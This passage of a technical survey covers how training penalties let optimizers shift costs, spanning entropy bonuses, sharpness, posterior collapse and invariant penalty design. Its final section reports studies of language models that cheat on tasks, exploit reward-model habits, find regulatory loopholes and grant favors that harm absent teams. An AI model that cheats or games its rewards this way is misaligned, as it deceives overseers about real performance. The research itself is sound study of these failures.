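Most tokens in a solution have low entropy. Jiang and colleagues found that the few with high entropy were often words such as "Then" and "Once", which can set the direction of the reasoning. Their method, SIREN, restricts each step to plausible tokens, then applies the entropy bonus only at the positions in each response where the remaining entropy is highest. It also steers entropy toward its starting level instead of maximizing it.

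On five mathematics benchmarks, SIREN raised average accuracy to 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary entropy bonus and 44.2% without one. Taking the most common answer among several samples gave 54.6%, 49.2% and 48.7%, respectively. About three-fifths of SIREN's lead over the ordinary bonus on this second measure came from solving five more problems across two 30-problem competitions. SIREN combines three changes, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right positions.

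High entropy is an imperfect sign of a decision. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, found high entropy mostly at the beginning and end of responses. To test which tokens mattered, they replaced a token with the most likely alternative, generated 32 continuations from each version and compared accuracy. Replacing early tokens changed accuracy significantly, but replacing late ones made little difference. A bonus on the highest-entropy positions would therefore also reward randomness near the end, where it hardly affects the result. Even at an early position, a change in accuracy doesn't show that the new token led to a different idea.

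Deng and colleagues also found that some loss of entropy is desirable. Early in training, when accuracy rose quickly, entropy fell fastest in wrong answers. The tokens that lost the most were unrelated to the task, such as "ornament" and "flirt", and garbled or mixed-language responses became rarer. A designer who saw only that average entropy was falling might add an entropy bonus and slow this improvement.

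### Different wording and different ideas

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of whole responses into parts. If the policy is correct with probability $p$, then

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, and the other two terms measure variety among correct and wrong responses. For correct responses with valid reasoning, the variety splits again:

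$$H_{\text{correct}} = H_{\text{strategy}} + H_{\text{wording}}$$

Suppose a policy uses two strategies equally often and words each in 1,000 equally likely ways. Its entropy over correct responses is $\ln 2 + \ln 1{,}000 \approx 7.6$ nats. If it drops one strategy but learns 3,000 equally likely ways to word the other, its entropy rises to $\ln 3{,}000 \approx 8.0$ nats. With a bonus, this counts as a cost shift because the measured entropy rose while the policy lost half its strategies. Real solutions run to hundreds of tokens and have far more possible wordings than strategies, so wording can easily account for most of the entropy.

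Yu and colleagues trained Qwen models of two sizes with six methods. Entropy did not predict which model would be most accurate. One method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 49% to 61% for one model size and from 36% to 71% for the other. In all twelve trained models, wrong answers had higher entropy per token than correct ones. High average entropy can therefore mean that a model is unsure about many problems it gets wrong.

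Very low entropy still coincided with less variety. The same method with near-zero entropy kept the smallest share of the original variety of strategies, 84% and 86%, and had the lowest chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts. Across methods, models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts, although this rests on five or six models per size, each trained once. Yu and colleagues did not measure wording entropy, so their experiments don't show how much of a typical entropy bonus goes to rewording.

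Fu and colleagues changed the bonus so that wrong answers earn nothing. Their "effective entropy" is

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy was 50.6% for the smaller model and 61.1% for the larger one, compared with 48.7% and 59.2% for the ordinary bonus.

They also counted the strategies used by two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with effective entropy and one without an entropy bonus. For each of 441 problems, they took eight correct solutions from each model, so that higher accuracy could not inflate the count. A program then grouped solutions that used the same mathematical plan, after the researchers had checked its groupings against human labels. The model trained with effective entropy used 2.68 strategies per problem, compared with 2.31 for the other model. This is direct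 evidence of more varied solutions, but the comparison did not include a model trained with an ordinary entropy bonus.

Effective entropy still increases when the policy learns new wordings for one correct strategy. It also grows with response length, because Fu and colleagues do not divide it by the number of tokens. If each token contributes 0.3 nats on average, a correct 1,000-token response adds 300 nats and a correct 2,000-token response adds 600. At their default coefficient of 0.0001, the bonuses are 0.03 and 0.06, so a policy can get a larger bonus by padding correct answers.

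*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards differences in meaning directly. It uses a trained classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing, then multiplies the resulting diversity score by a quality score, so a response must be both good and different to earn a high reward. When a count of distinct four-word sequences replaced the classifier, the policy often switched to another language on mathematics questions or commented on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy fell below that of a model trained with no diversity reward.

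The result depends on what the classifier treats as different. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* groups mathematics responses by their final answer, so an algebraic solution and a geometric one count as the same if both reach 12. This works for the paper's purpose of sorting training problems by difficulty, but a reward based on it would favor disagreement about the answer. *SetPO* (2026) compares whole responses using text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and gives a higher reward to those least similar to the rest. If the embeddings also reflect tone or notation, the policy can earn the reward by changing those.

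A reward for difference may also stop working after a while. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), researchers rewarded language models in a group conversation for moving away in meaning from recent messages, the start of the conversation and one another. The reward raised measured diversity substantially at first but was not enough to sustain it, and the models soon introduced far fewer new words than they did without the reward.

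### Continuous actions

In robotics, an action is often a number, such as the force on a joint, and entropy becomes an integral over a probability density $\rho$:

$$h = -\int \rho(a) \log \rho(a)\, da$$

The entropy of a policy over continuous actions depends on the units. A policy that picks a speed uniformly between 0 and 2 meters per second has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The same policy has an entropy of 5.3 in centimeters per second, where the range is 200 wide, and −6.2 in kilometers per second. *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying two coordinates by $a$ and $b$ adds $\log |ab|$ to the entropy. Entropy over tokens doesn't have this problem, because renumbering the vocabulary doesn't change any token's probability.

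A fixed change of units is harmless under an ordinary entropy bonus because it only adds a constant to the entropy, which doesn't change the gradient. But *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can also raise its entropy by widening its own range of actions. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal distribution adds 0.69 nats, whether or not the larger actions lead anywhere new.

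Physical limits on actions make the choice of coordinates more important. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained simulated legs with 80 muscles to walk. The policy draws a number $u$ from a normal distribution, and the program squeezes it into a muscle command between 0 and 1 with $a = (\tanh u + 1)/2$. The two entropies differ by a term for how much the formula stretches or compresses each region:

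$$H(a) = H(u) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{da}{du}\right]$$

For one muscle with $u$ centered on zero, widening the distribution of $u$ has opposite effects on the two entropies:

| Standard deviation of $u$ | Entropy of $u$ | Entropy of $a$ | Commands within 5% of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | −0.02 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.72 | −11.6 | 88% |

A bonus on the entropy of $u$ favors the second policy, which mostly turns muscles fully on or fully off, while a bonus on the entropy of $a$ favors the first, whose commands are spread almost evenly over the whole range.

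The trained policies followed this pattern. With a bonus on $u$, 71% of muscle commands across three training runs were within 5% of a limit, compared with 30% with no bonus and 19% with a bonus on $a$. Extreme commands are not always bad. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which on-off policies solved many control tasks. The bonus on $u$ shifts a cost only if the designer also wanted the policy to try intermediate forces.

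Measuring the entropy of $a$ can also miss changes in the policy. In one humanoid task in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), the distribution before squeezing grew wider, while more actions ended up near the limits. These effects offset each other, so the total entropy barely changed.

*Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference* avoids the dependence on coordinates by measuring a density $p$ against a reference density $m$. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so $-\int p \log (p/m)$ keeps its value. If $m$ is uniform over the possible muscle commands, this equals the entropy of $a$. The designer still has to choose $m$, and that choice determines which behavior counts as most random.

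## Building penalties that do not change under a shift

An invariant penalty keeps its value under a stated set of changes. For example, measuring entropy against a reference density makes it independent of coordinates, and weighting an L1 penalty by decoder norms makes it independent of scale. Designers can build such penalties in several ways, but only for some kinds of shift.

### A formal definition

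Let $G$ be a set of transformations of a model's parameters $\theta$ that keep the task result, so that $T(g\theta) = T(\theta)$ for every $g$ in $G$. A penalty $C$ is invariant under $G$ if

$$C(g\theta) = C(\theta) \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every } \theta$$

The objective $T - \lambda C$ then has the same value before and after each transformation for any $\lambda$, so the optimizer gains nothing by applying the transformation.

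A penalty is invariant only relative to a chosen set of transformations. Swapping two hidden units leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged, but doubling one unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that leave a network's output the same on every input. The table lists some of them, each with a quantity it preserves.

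| Component | Change that preserves the output | Quantity that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Incoming weights times $c$, outgoing weights divided by $c$ | Product of the two norms |
| Squared-ReLU unit | Incoming weights times $c$, outgoing weights divided by $c^2$ | Outgoing norm times the square of the incoming norm |
| Query and key matrices in attention | $A \to AM^{-1}$, $B \to BM^{\top}$ for any invertible $M$ | The product $AB^{\top}$ |
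| Softmax classifier | Add the same vector to every class's weights | Differences between classes |
| Layer before batch normalization | Incoming weights of a unit times $c$ | Direction of those weights |

The first two rows show that a fix for one architecture can fail on another. Penalizing the product of the two norms stops the optimizer from lowering the penalty by rescaling a ReLU network. In a squared-ReLU network, however, the optimizer can halve the product by doubling the incoming weights and quartering the outgoing ones, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

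Designers can use derivatives to test for invariance when the transformations are gradual. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) proves that a connected family of transformations preserves a loss exactly when, at every point, the loss has zero slope in the directions the transformations move the parameters. The same test works for a penalty. For example, multiplying one weight $a$ by a positive factor and dividing another weight $b$ by the same factor moves $(a, b)$ in the direction $(a, -b)$. For positive weights, the penalty $ab$ has slope $ab - ab = 0$ in that direction, so the rescaling doesn't change it. The penalty $(a^2+b^2)/2$ has slope $a^2 - b^2$, which is 15 when $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, so the rescaling does change it. The test doesn't cover abrupt changes, such as swapping two units.

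A measurement can also change when the model's function does not. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a statistic that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. Karasan rotated the activations and adjusted the neighboring weights to keep the model's function the same. Across five models and three subject areas, the rotation changed a median of 26% of the judgments at a fixed threshold. Rerunning the statistic with new random seeds changed none of 1,200 judgments. If a designer used this statistic as a penalty, an optimizer could change the penalty without changing what the model does.

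### Four constructions

**Fix a standard form.** The designer chooses a rule $N$ that sends all equivalent versions of a model to the same representative, and penalizes the representative:

$$C_{\text{std}}(\theta) = C(N(\theta)), \qquad N(g\theta) = N(\theta)$$

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, builds such a penalty for the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Opazo's standard form removes this shift by subtracting the average row from each row. With three classes, one input feature and rows of 5, 6 and 7, the squared weights add up to 110. The centered rows are −1, 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. Rows of 105, 106 and 107 also give 2, because their centered rows are the same.

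The choice of standard form affects the penalty. A common alternative to centering is to pick a reference class and subtract its row from all the others. In the example, the penalty is then 5, 2 or 5, depending on the class. Each choice is invariant as long as the designer keeps the same reference class, but the two 5s penalize the same classifier more heavily. Opazo proves that the average over classes, here 4, is always twice the centered value.

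Another standard form fixes decoder norms at one. For whole ReLU networks, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses an algorithm that rescales any set of weights into a normalized version that computes the same function.

**Take the lowest value over all equivalent versions.** In symbols,

$$C_{\min}(\theta) = \inf_{g \in G} C(g\theta)$$

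If combining or undoing transformations in $G$ always gives another transformation in $G$, equivalent models have the same set of equivalents, and therefore the same lowest penalty within that set. Using this lowest value as the penalty means the optimizer can't reduce it by switching to an equivalent model. In the softmax example, this method gives the same answer as centering, since subtracting the average minimizes the sum of squares. For two ReLU weights in series, it turns weight decay into $|ab|$.

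Neyshabur and colleagues found the lowest value that rescaling can give a penalty on the largest norm of any unit's incoming weights. In the earlier network with path products of 4 and 3, this minimum is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. With two layers of weights, the square of the minimum is the path norm, here 7, so a program can compute the minimum without searching through rescalings.

A larger set of transformations can give a lower minimum. For example, a network that computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with two hidden units has a path norm of 5, which rescaling can't change. A network with one hidden unit computes the same function with a path norm of 1. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) takes the minimum over one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of every finite width and shows that it equals a measure of the function itself.

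**Measure the function or its outcomes.** The penalty can ignore the parameters and depend only on what the model computes, or on what happens when it acts:

$$C_{\text{out}}(\theta) = F(f_\theta)$$

Suppose a designer tries to keep a model close to a reference model by penalizing the squared distance between their weights. If the reference has weights of 4 and 1 in series and the model has 2 and 2, the penalty is 5 even though both compute the same function. A penalty on the KL divergence between their outputs would be zero. An occupancy penalty also compares the states those outputs lead to.

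**Charge both places the cost can go.** If the designer can measure the remainder $U$, the penalty can include it at a rate $\mu$:

$$C_{\text{both}} = C + \mu\, U$$

In the earlier threshold example, each unit of work left to the user ($u$) saves the model half a unit of its own ($x$), so $x + \mu u$ does not change under a shift when $\mu = 1/2$. At $\mu = 1$, the penalty equals the total work, which rises with every unit shifted. The designer doesn't need to know the exact rate, because any $\mu$ of at least 1/2 removes the incentive to shift work, whatever the penalty's coefficient. When two factors trade off by multiplication, as activations and decoder norms do, the penalty has to use their product instead of their sum.

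### Sharpness under rescaling

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Researchers have long suspected that models at flat minima do better on new data, and some train with sharpness as a penalty. A common measure takes the worst change within a distance $\rho$ of the weights $w$:

$$S(w) = \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \leq \rho} L(w + \epsilon) - L(w)$$

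Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling can change sharpness without changing the network's function. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights, $L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha)$. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. Differentiating both sides twice gives

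$$H(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha) = D\, H(\theta_1, \theta_2)\, D, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix}$$

Curvature within the first layer is divided by $\alpha^2$, and curvature within the second is multiplied by it.

For example, two positive weights $a$ and $b$ in series with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$ fit perfectly whenever $ab = 1$, and the largest curvature there is $a^2 + b^2$. This curvature is 2 when both weights are 1, and 9.1 when they are 3 and 1/3. With $\rho = 0.1$, the sharpness is about 0.011 at the first pair and 0.046 at the second. An optimizer that starts at the second pair can cut a sharpness penalty by about three quarters just by rescaling the weights.

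Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with nonzero curvature in such a network has equivalent minima whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. A very sharp minimum can therefore generalize as well as a flat one. Flatness can also be measured by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low, but this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero, so it can't rank those minima.

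Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, corrected this by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight it applies to. If $T_w$ is the diagonal matrix of the absolute weights, adaptive sharpness is

$$S_A(w) = \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1} \epsilon \rVert \leq \rho} L(w + \epsilon) - L(w)$$

At weights of 3 and 1/3, relative changes of $u$ and $v$ turn the product into $3(1+u) \cdot \frac{1}{3}(1+v) = (1+u)(1+v)$, the same as at weights of 1 and 1, so adaptive sharpness is 0.011 at both. In general, the method needs $T_{Aw}^{-1}A = T_w^{-1}$ for any rescaling $A$ that preserves the loss. Every allowed change at $w$ then has a counterpart at $Aw$ with the same effect on the loss. This applies the standard-form construction to the perturbations instead of the weights. In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to $T_w$ for stability, so the invariance is only approximate.

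They compared both measures with the gap between training and test performance in networks trained with different settings. The rank correlation with this gap was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, which directly affects the scale of the weights, the correlation was −0.297 for ordinary sharpness and 0.534 for adaptive sharpness. Among networks that differed only in dropout rate, the correlations were 0.102 and −0.092, respectively.

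Later evidence is less favorable. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested sharpness measures, including rescaling-invariant ones, mostly on transformers. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization and tended to track training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), regularized models often reached sharper minima while generalizing better. Adaptive sharpness prevents the optimizer from lowering the penalty just by rescaling weights, but it may still be a poor proxy for generalization.

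Other researchers have redefined distance in parameter space. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance by how much the model's output distribution changes, and proves that the resulting sharpness stays the same under parameter changes that preserve the model's function. *Monge SAM* (2025) measures distance along the loss surface, using the matrix $I + \nabla L\, \nabla L^{\top}$. The gradient is zero at an exact minimum, so the matrix reduces to $I$ there and distance is measured in the ordinary way. The two minima in the example would therefore still have different sharpness.

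Opazo found a free shift in a recent measure of flatness in a classifier's last layer,

$$\lVert W \rVert^2\, \lVert h \rVert^2\, (1 - \lVert p \rVert^2)$$

where $W$ holds the class weights, $h$ is the input to the layer and $p$ the vector of class probabilities. Researchers had used it in training to test whether networks need flat minima to generalize. When training rewards a higher value, the optimizer can raise it by adding the same vector to every row of $W$. Opazo shows that each step multiplies the average row by a factor above 1, although this row has no effect on the predictions. In five image-classification runs that limited only the centered weights, the norm of this shared component grew past 1,000.

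The measure also makes models with the same predictions learn differently. Opazo made 45 pairs of such models by shifting one model's rows until its measure was 100 times the other's. After one update, the predictions differed in every pair. In five image classifiers trained end to end, at least one class probability differed by 0.99 or more within each pair. With centered rows, the differences in all the image tests were below $10^{-13}$. Opazo deliberately chose large shifts. In ordinary training, the uncentered measure started only 10% to 12% above the centered one, and weight decay reduced the gap.

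With centering, weights that differ only by a shift get the same updates as well as the same penalty, because adding a constant to the weights does not change the gradients, whereas rescaling them does.

### Posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to generate data such as images by way of a short code. An encoder turns an input $x$ into a distribution over codes, $e(z \mid x)$. A decoder, $d(x \mid z)$, gives the probability of each possible input given the code. A third distribution, $m(z)$, describes codes in general, without reference to any input. Training minimizes $D + \beta R$, where

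$$D = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(x \mid z)\right], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e(z \mid x)}{m(z)}\right]$$

The distortion $D$ is the negative of the task term, and it is low when the decoder can recover the input. The rate $R$ is a KL penalty on the code. Standard training sets $\beta$ to 1, which makes $-(D + R)$ the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

The penalty is meant to produce a compact code that keeps what matters about the input. If the decoder is strong enough to model the data without the code, the optimizer can instead bring $R$ to zero by making the code independent of the input. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Anyone who wants to use the code, for instance to sort images by subject, then has to extract that information from the images themselves.

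Suppose the data consist of four equally likely images, which have an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. The code can identify the image, identify which of two pairs it belongs to, or contain nothing. A decoder that models the data perfectly gives these results:

| Code | $R$ | $D$ | Total at $\beta = 0.9$ | Total at $\beta = 1$ | Total at $\beta = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the image | 1.39 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
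| Identifies the pair | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Contains nothing | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

All three models generate the four images equally often. At $\beta = 1$, the objective weights rate and distortion equally, so moving information between the code and the decoder does not change its value. This invariance is a problem because the objective does not favor a useful code over an empty one. When $\beta > 1$, it favors the empty code.

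Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, made the difference visible by reporting $R$ and $D$ separately. If $H$ is the entropy of the data and $I$ is the mutual information, meaning how much the code reveals about the input, they show that

$$H - D \leq I \leq R$$

A rate near zero therefore means that the code carries almost no information, but the rate can be high even when the code is uninformative, because a badly fitting $m$ also raises $R$.

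In a synthetic test, a hidden variable with two values generated the data, and observations carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A model trained with the ordinary objective learned the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. Alemi and colleagues then trained the same model to minimize $D + |\sigma - R|$ with a target rate $\sigma$ of 0.5. The rate reached 0.4999, and the codes formed two clusters that closely matched the hidden variable. The model could also have met the target with a badly fitting $m$ and a code that carried no information, but its distortion would then have been 0.5 nats higher.

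They also trained a VAE with a powerful decoder on images of handwritten digits, using several values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | $R$ | $D$ | $R + D$ | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Good new images, but an 8 comes back as a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Keeps the digit and stroke width, varies the details |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly perfect copies, poor new images |

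The first two models differ by only 0.3 nats in the total, so someone who looked only at the ELBO would hardly notice that one had an empty code. The third has the opposite problem, because at least 75 of its 156 nats carry no information about the image. The entropy of these images is at most about 80.2 nats, and no code can carry more information about them than that.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold at which the KL term changes abruptly. A VAE collapses when the variance its decoder assumes exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. For example, if that largest variance is 2, the VAE collapses with a decoder variance of 3 but not with a decoder variance of 1.

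Language models make collapse especially likely. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) studies a system in which one component picks a code, meant to represent a reasoning strategy, and a language model writes the answer. A pretrained model can already write answers without a code, so ignoring the code is an optimal solution and close to where training starts.

"Free bits" is an older remedy that removes the reward for emptying the code completely. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) gives the formula as

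$$\sum_k \max(\mathrm{KL}_k, \delta)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the penalty on dimension $k$ of the code and $\delta$ is a floor. With ten dimensions and a floor of 0.1, the penalty never falls below 1 nat, so emptying the code further saves nothing. In a standard VAE, the decoder can use this free allowance to reduce distortion. The paper does not use the method for its own design, because the argument assumes that the code reaches the output only through such a decoder.

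*Unified Latents (UL)* (2026) addresses the same problem in image generation. Developers of earlier systems set the KL weight by hand, which made it hard to know how much information the code held. UL trains the encoder together with a diffusion model of the codes, and its objective gives a tight upper bound on the number of bits they contain.

### Limits of invariance

If a penalty is invariant under every parameter change that preserves a model's function, it depends only on that function. For any two parameter settings that give the same function, one such change swaps them and leaves every other setting alone, so the penalty must be equal at both. It therefore cannot penalize anything internal, such as how many units are active or whether a person can interpret them.

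Networks that compute the same function can have very different internals. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyzed two-layer linear networks trained to place items in a hierarchy. They could arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output. Among solutions with the smallest total squared weights, however, the training data completely determined how similar any two items' representations were. A penalty on the weights can thus favor orderly internals because it is not invariant to weight changes that preserve the output, and a penalty on the function would lose that effect.

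A designer should therefore include in $G$ only changes that leave the intended cost the same. For a sparse autoencoder, these include rescaling and reordering latents. Merging "short" with "starts with S" keeps the reconstructions the same on every input that occurs, but it makes the latents harder to interpret, so it doesn't belong in $G$ and the penalty should go up when the optimizer does it.

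Taking the lowest value over equivalents may also be impractical. The path norm is easy to compute, but other minima are not. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) shows that, for small networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of hidden units would be enough if each weight could first move slightly. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently. An approximate search doesn't guarantee that equivalent parameters get the same penalty. It may find a lower value from one starting point than from an equivalent one, and the optimizer can then lower the penalty by moving to where the search works better.

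Substitutions and concentrations are not symmetries, because they change what the model does. No transformation in $G$ describes them, so the designer needs a bound instead:

$$K(\theta) \leq B(C(\theta))$$

Here $K$ is the intended cost and $B$ is an increasing function. If this inequality holds for every model that training could reach, lowering the penalty also lowers the upper bound on $K$. The chi-squared penalties described earlier provide such bounds for rare, extreme changes.

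The way a penalty combines its parts determines how tight the ceiling is. Suppose the intended cost is the largest divergence at any of 1,000 tokens. An average of 0.02 nats allows up to 20 nats at one token, while a root mean square of 0.02 allows at most 0.63. In the earlier example of concentration, the average halved, but the root mean square would have risen from 0.02 to 0.22. A useful correction at a critical token would also raise the root mean square, since it measures only how concentrated a change is.

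A bound that holds on average may fail in individual cases. Opazo gives an example in which a classifier sees the same input three times, twice labeled 1 and once labeled 0. At the best fit, the three gradients average to zero, but none of them is zero. A published robustness guarantee treated each one as zero. When the input changed from 1 to 0.99, the loss on an example labeled 1 rose by more than 210 times what the guarantee allowed. Centering the rows would not have fixed this, because the missing gradient term is a separate error.

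### Penalties, shifts and repairs

| Penalty or bonus | Shift it permits | Construction that removes or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on sparse-autoencoder activations | Shrink activations and enlarge decoder directions | Charge both places (weight by decoder norm), or fix a standard form (unit norms) |
| L0 or L1 on each input | Merge one concept into another's latent | No full repair; nested reconstruction or a penalty across inputs reduces merging |
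| Weight decay in ReLU networks | Balance incoming and outgoing weights | Lowest value over equivalents (path norm) |
| Weight decay before normalization | Shrink the weights without changing the function | Standard form (fixed norms), which also removes the effect on learning speed |
| Sharpness | Rescale layers against each other | Standard form for perturbations (adaptive sharpness) |
| Flatness measure of a softmax layer | Add the same vector to every row | Standard form (centered rows), which is also the lowest value |
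| KL on the code of a VAE | Empty the code and rely on the decoder | No invariant repair; a target rate, with rate and distortion reported separately |
| KL on actions | Let small changes build up into different outcomes | Measure outcomes (occupancy penalty) |
| KL averaged over responses | Make extreme changes in rare responses | A bound (chi-squared or Rényi budget, or bounded rewards) |
| Length of the reasoning text only | Move work into the final answer | Charge both places (count the whole response) |
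| Length of a single response | Leave work to the user or to later turns | Charge both places (count everything up to a usable result) |
| Entropy over the whole vocabulary | Spread probability over nonsense tokens | No full repair; counting only plausible tokens still rewards rewording |
| Entropy of an action before squeezing | Push actions to their limits | Measure outcomes (entropy of the executed action) |

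## What to do when no invariant penalty is available

For some penalties, nobody has found a version that stays the same under every shift that matters. For example, a limit on active latents still favors merging concepts, and an entropy bonus still rewards rewording. The designer can add more terms to the objective, set a target range for the penalized quantity, or penalize changes in things the objective leaves out. All of these leave some shifts possible, so the designer also needs tests to detect them.

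### Adding a term for every shift

If the optimizer shifts a cost to an unpenalized quantity, the designer can penalize that quantity too. Lambert gives an early example from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The training made the model worse on public language benchmarks, so the developers added a term that rewarded it for predicting pretraining text.

Added terms can work well when the designer can detect the unwanted behavior. *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever a model was caught cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, while true performance kept improving. The effect carried over to other programming tasks. As the penalty increased, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

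*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a success with greater drawbacks, in language-model agents that do one another favors. When researchers penalized favors that harmed an absent team, the harm rate on risky requests fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of these requests that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help dropped by the same 7 percentage points.

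The main objection to adding penalty terms is that each new one still leaves other quantities unpenalized. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about arbitrarily large losses applies to any incomplete objective, even one that omits a single attribute. The designer also has to notice a shift before penalizing it.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model against learned reward models for counseling replies and short stories. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 responses and could propose a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favor. A third model checked every response for the listed habits, and each one it found lowered the response's reward by 0.5. The program dropped a penalty once no sampled response triggered it. The table shows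 scores on benchmarks that were not used in the reward.

| Training | Counseling, peak | Counseling, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the penalties, quality still fell from its peak, but less than half as much as without them. However, the method could only react to habits that had already appeared. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties until the list included a penalty for it. Over 200 steps, the counseling run accumulated 20 different penalties, and the active list tended to grow because the most common habits never quite disappeared. These habits exploited the task term, but a designer who patches cost shifts one at a time has the same problem.

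In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose strategies in simulations of real regulations and patched each successful exploit with a new rule. In five environments they continued for 100 rounds. New loopholes kept appearing until the end, though some were the same exploit reworded to fit the latest rule. In most environments, the highest scores came early. This was a hard test for patching because the reward favored strategies that beat the previous best score, and because a language model wrote the rules, many of which did not address the underlying mechanism. Wang and colleagues argue more generally for structural fixes, such as more detailed reward signals, over patches for individual behaviors.

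The regress can end if every remaining shift loses more task score than it saves in penalty. Suppose a length penalty subtracts 0.0005 per token, and a model can leave work to the user in three ways, which lose 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0008 of task score per token saved. Once the designer has penalized the first two, the model has no reason to use the third, because it would lower the total score. If the designer raises the length penalty to 0.001, the third becomes worthwhile. Shifts that lose no task score are worthwhile under any length penalty, so the designer has to remove every one of them.

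### Aiming at a range

An ordinary penalty keeps rewarding further reductions after the measured cost has reached an acceptable level. A designer can avoid this by setting a target. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for the KL penalty adjusts the coefficient after each step:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)$$

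Here "clip" keeps the error between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 8 nats and a measured value of 8.8, the error is 0.1 and the coefficient rises by 1%. Even at the maximum rate, the coefficient takes about 35 steps to double, so a policy that changes suddenly can exceed the target for a while. An earlier algorithm doubled or halved the coefficient instead. According to Lambert, developers who still use a KL penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed coefficient.

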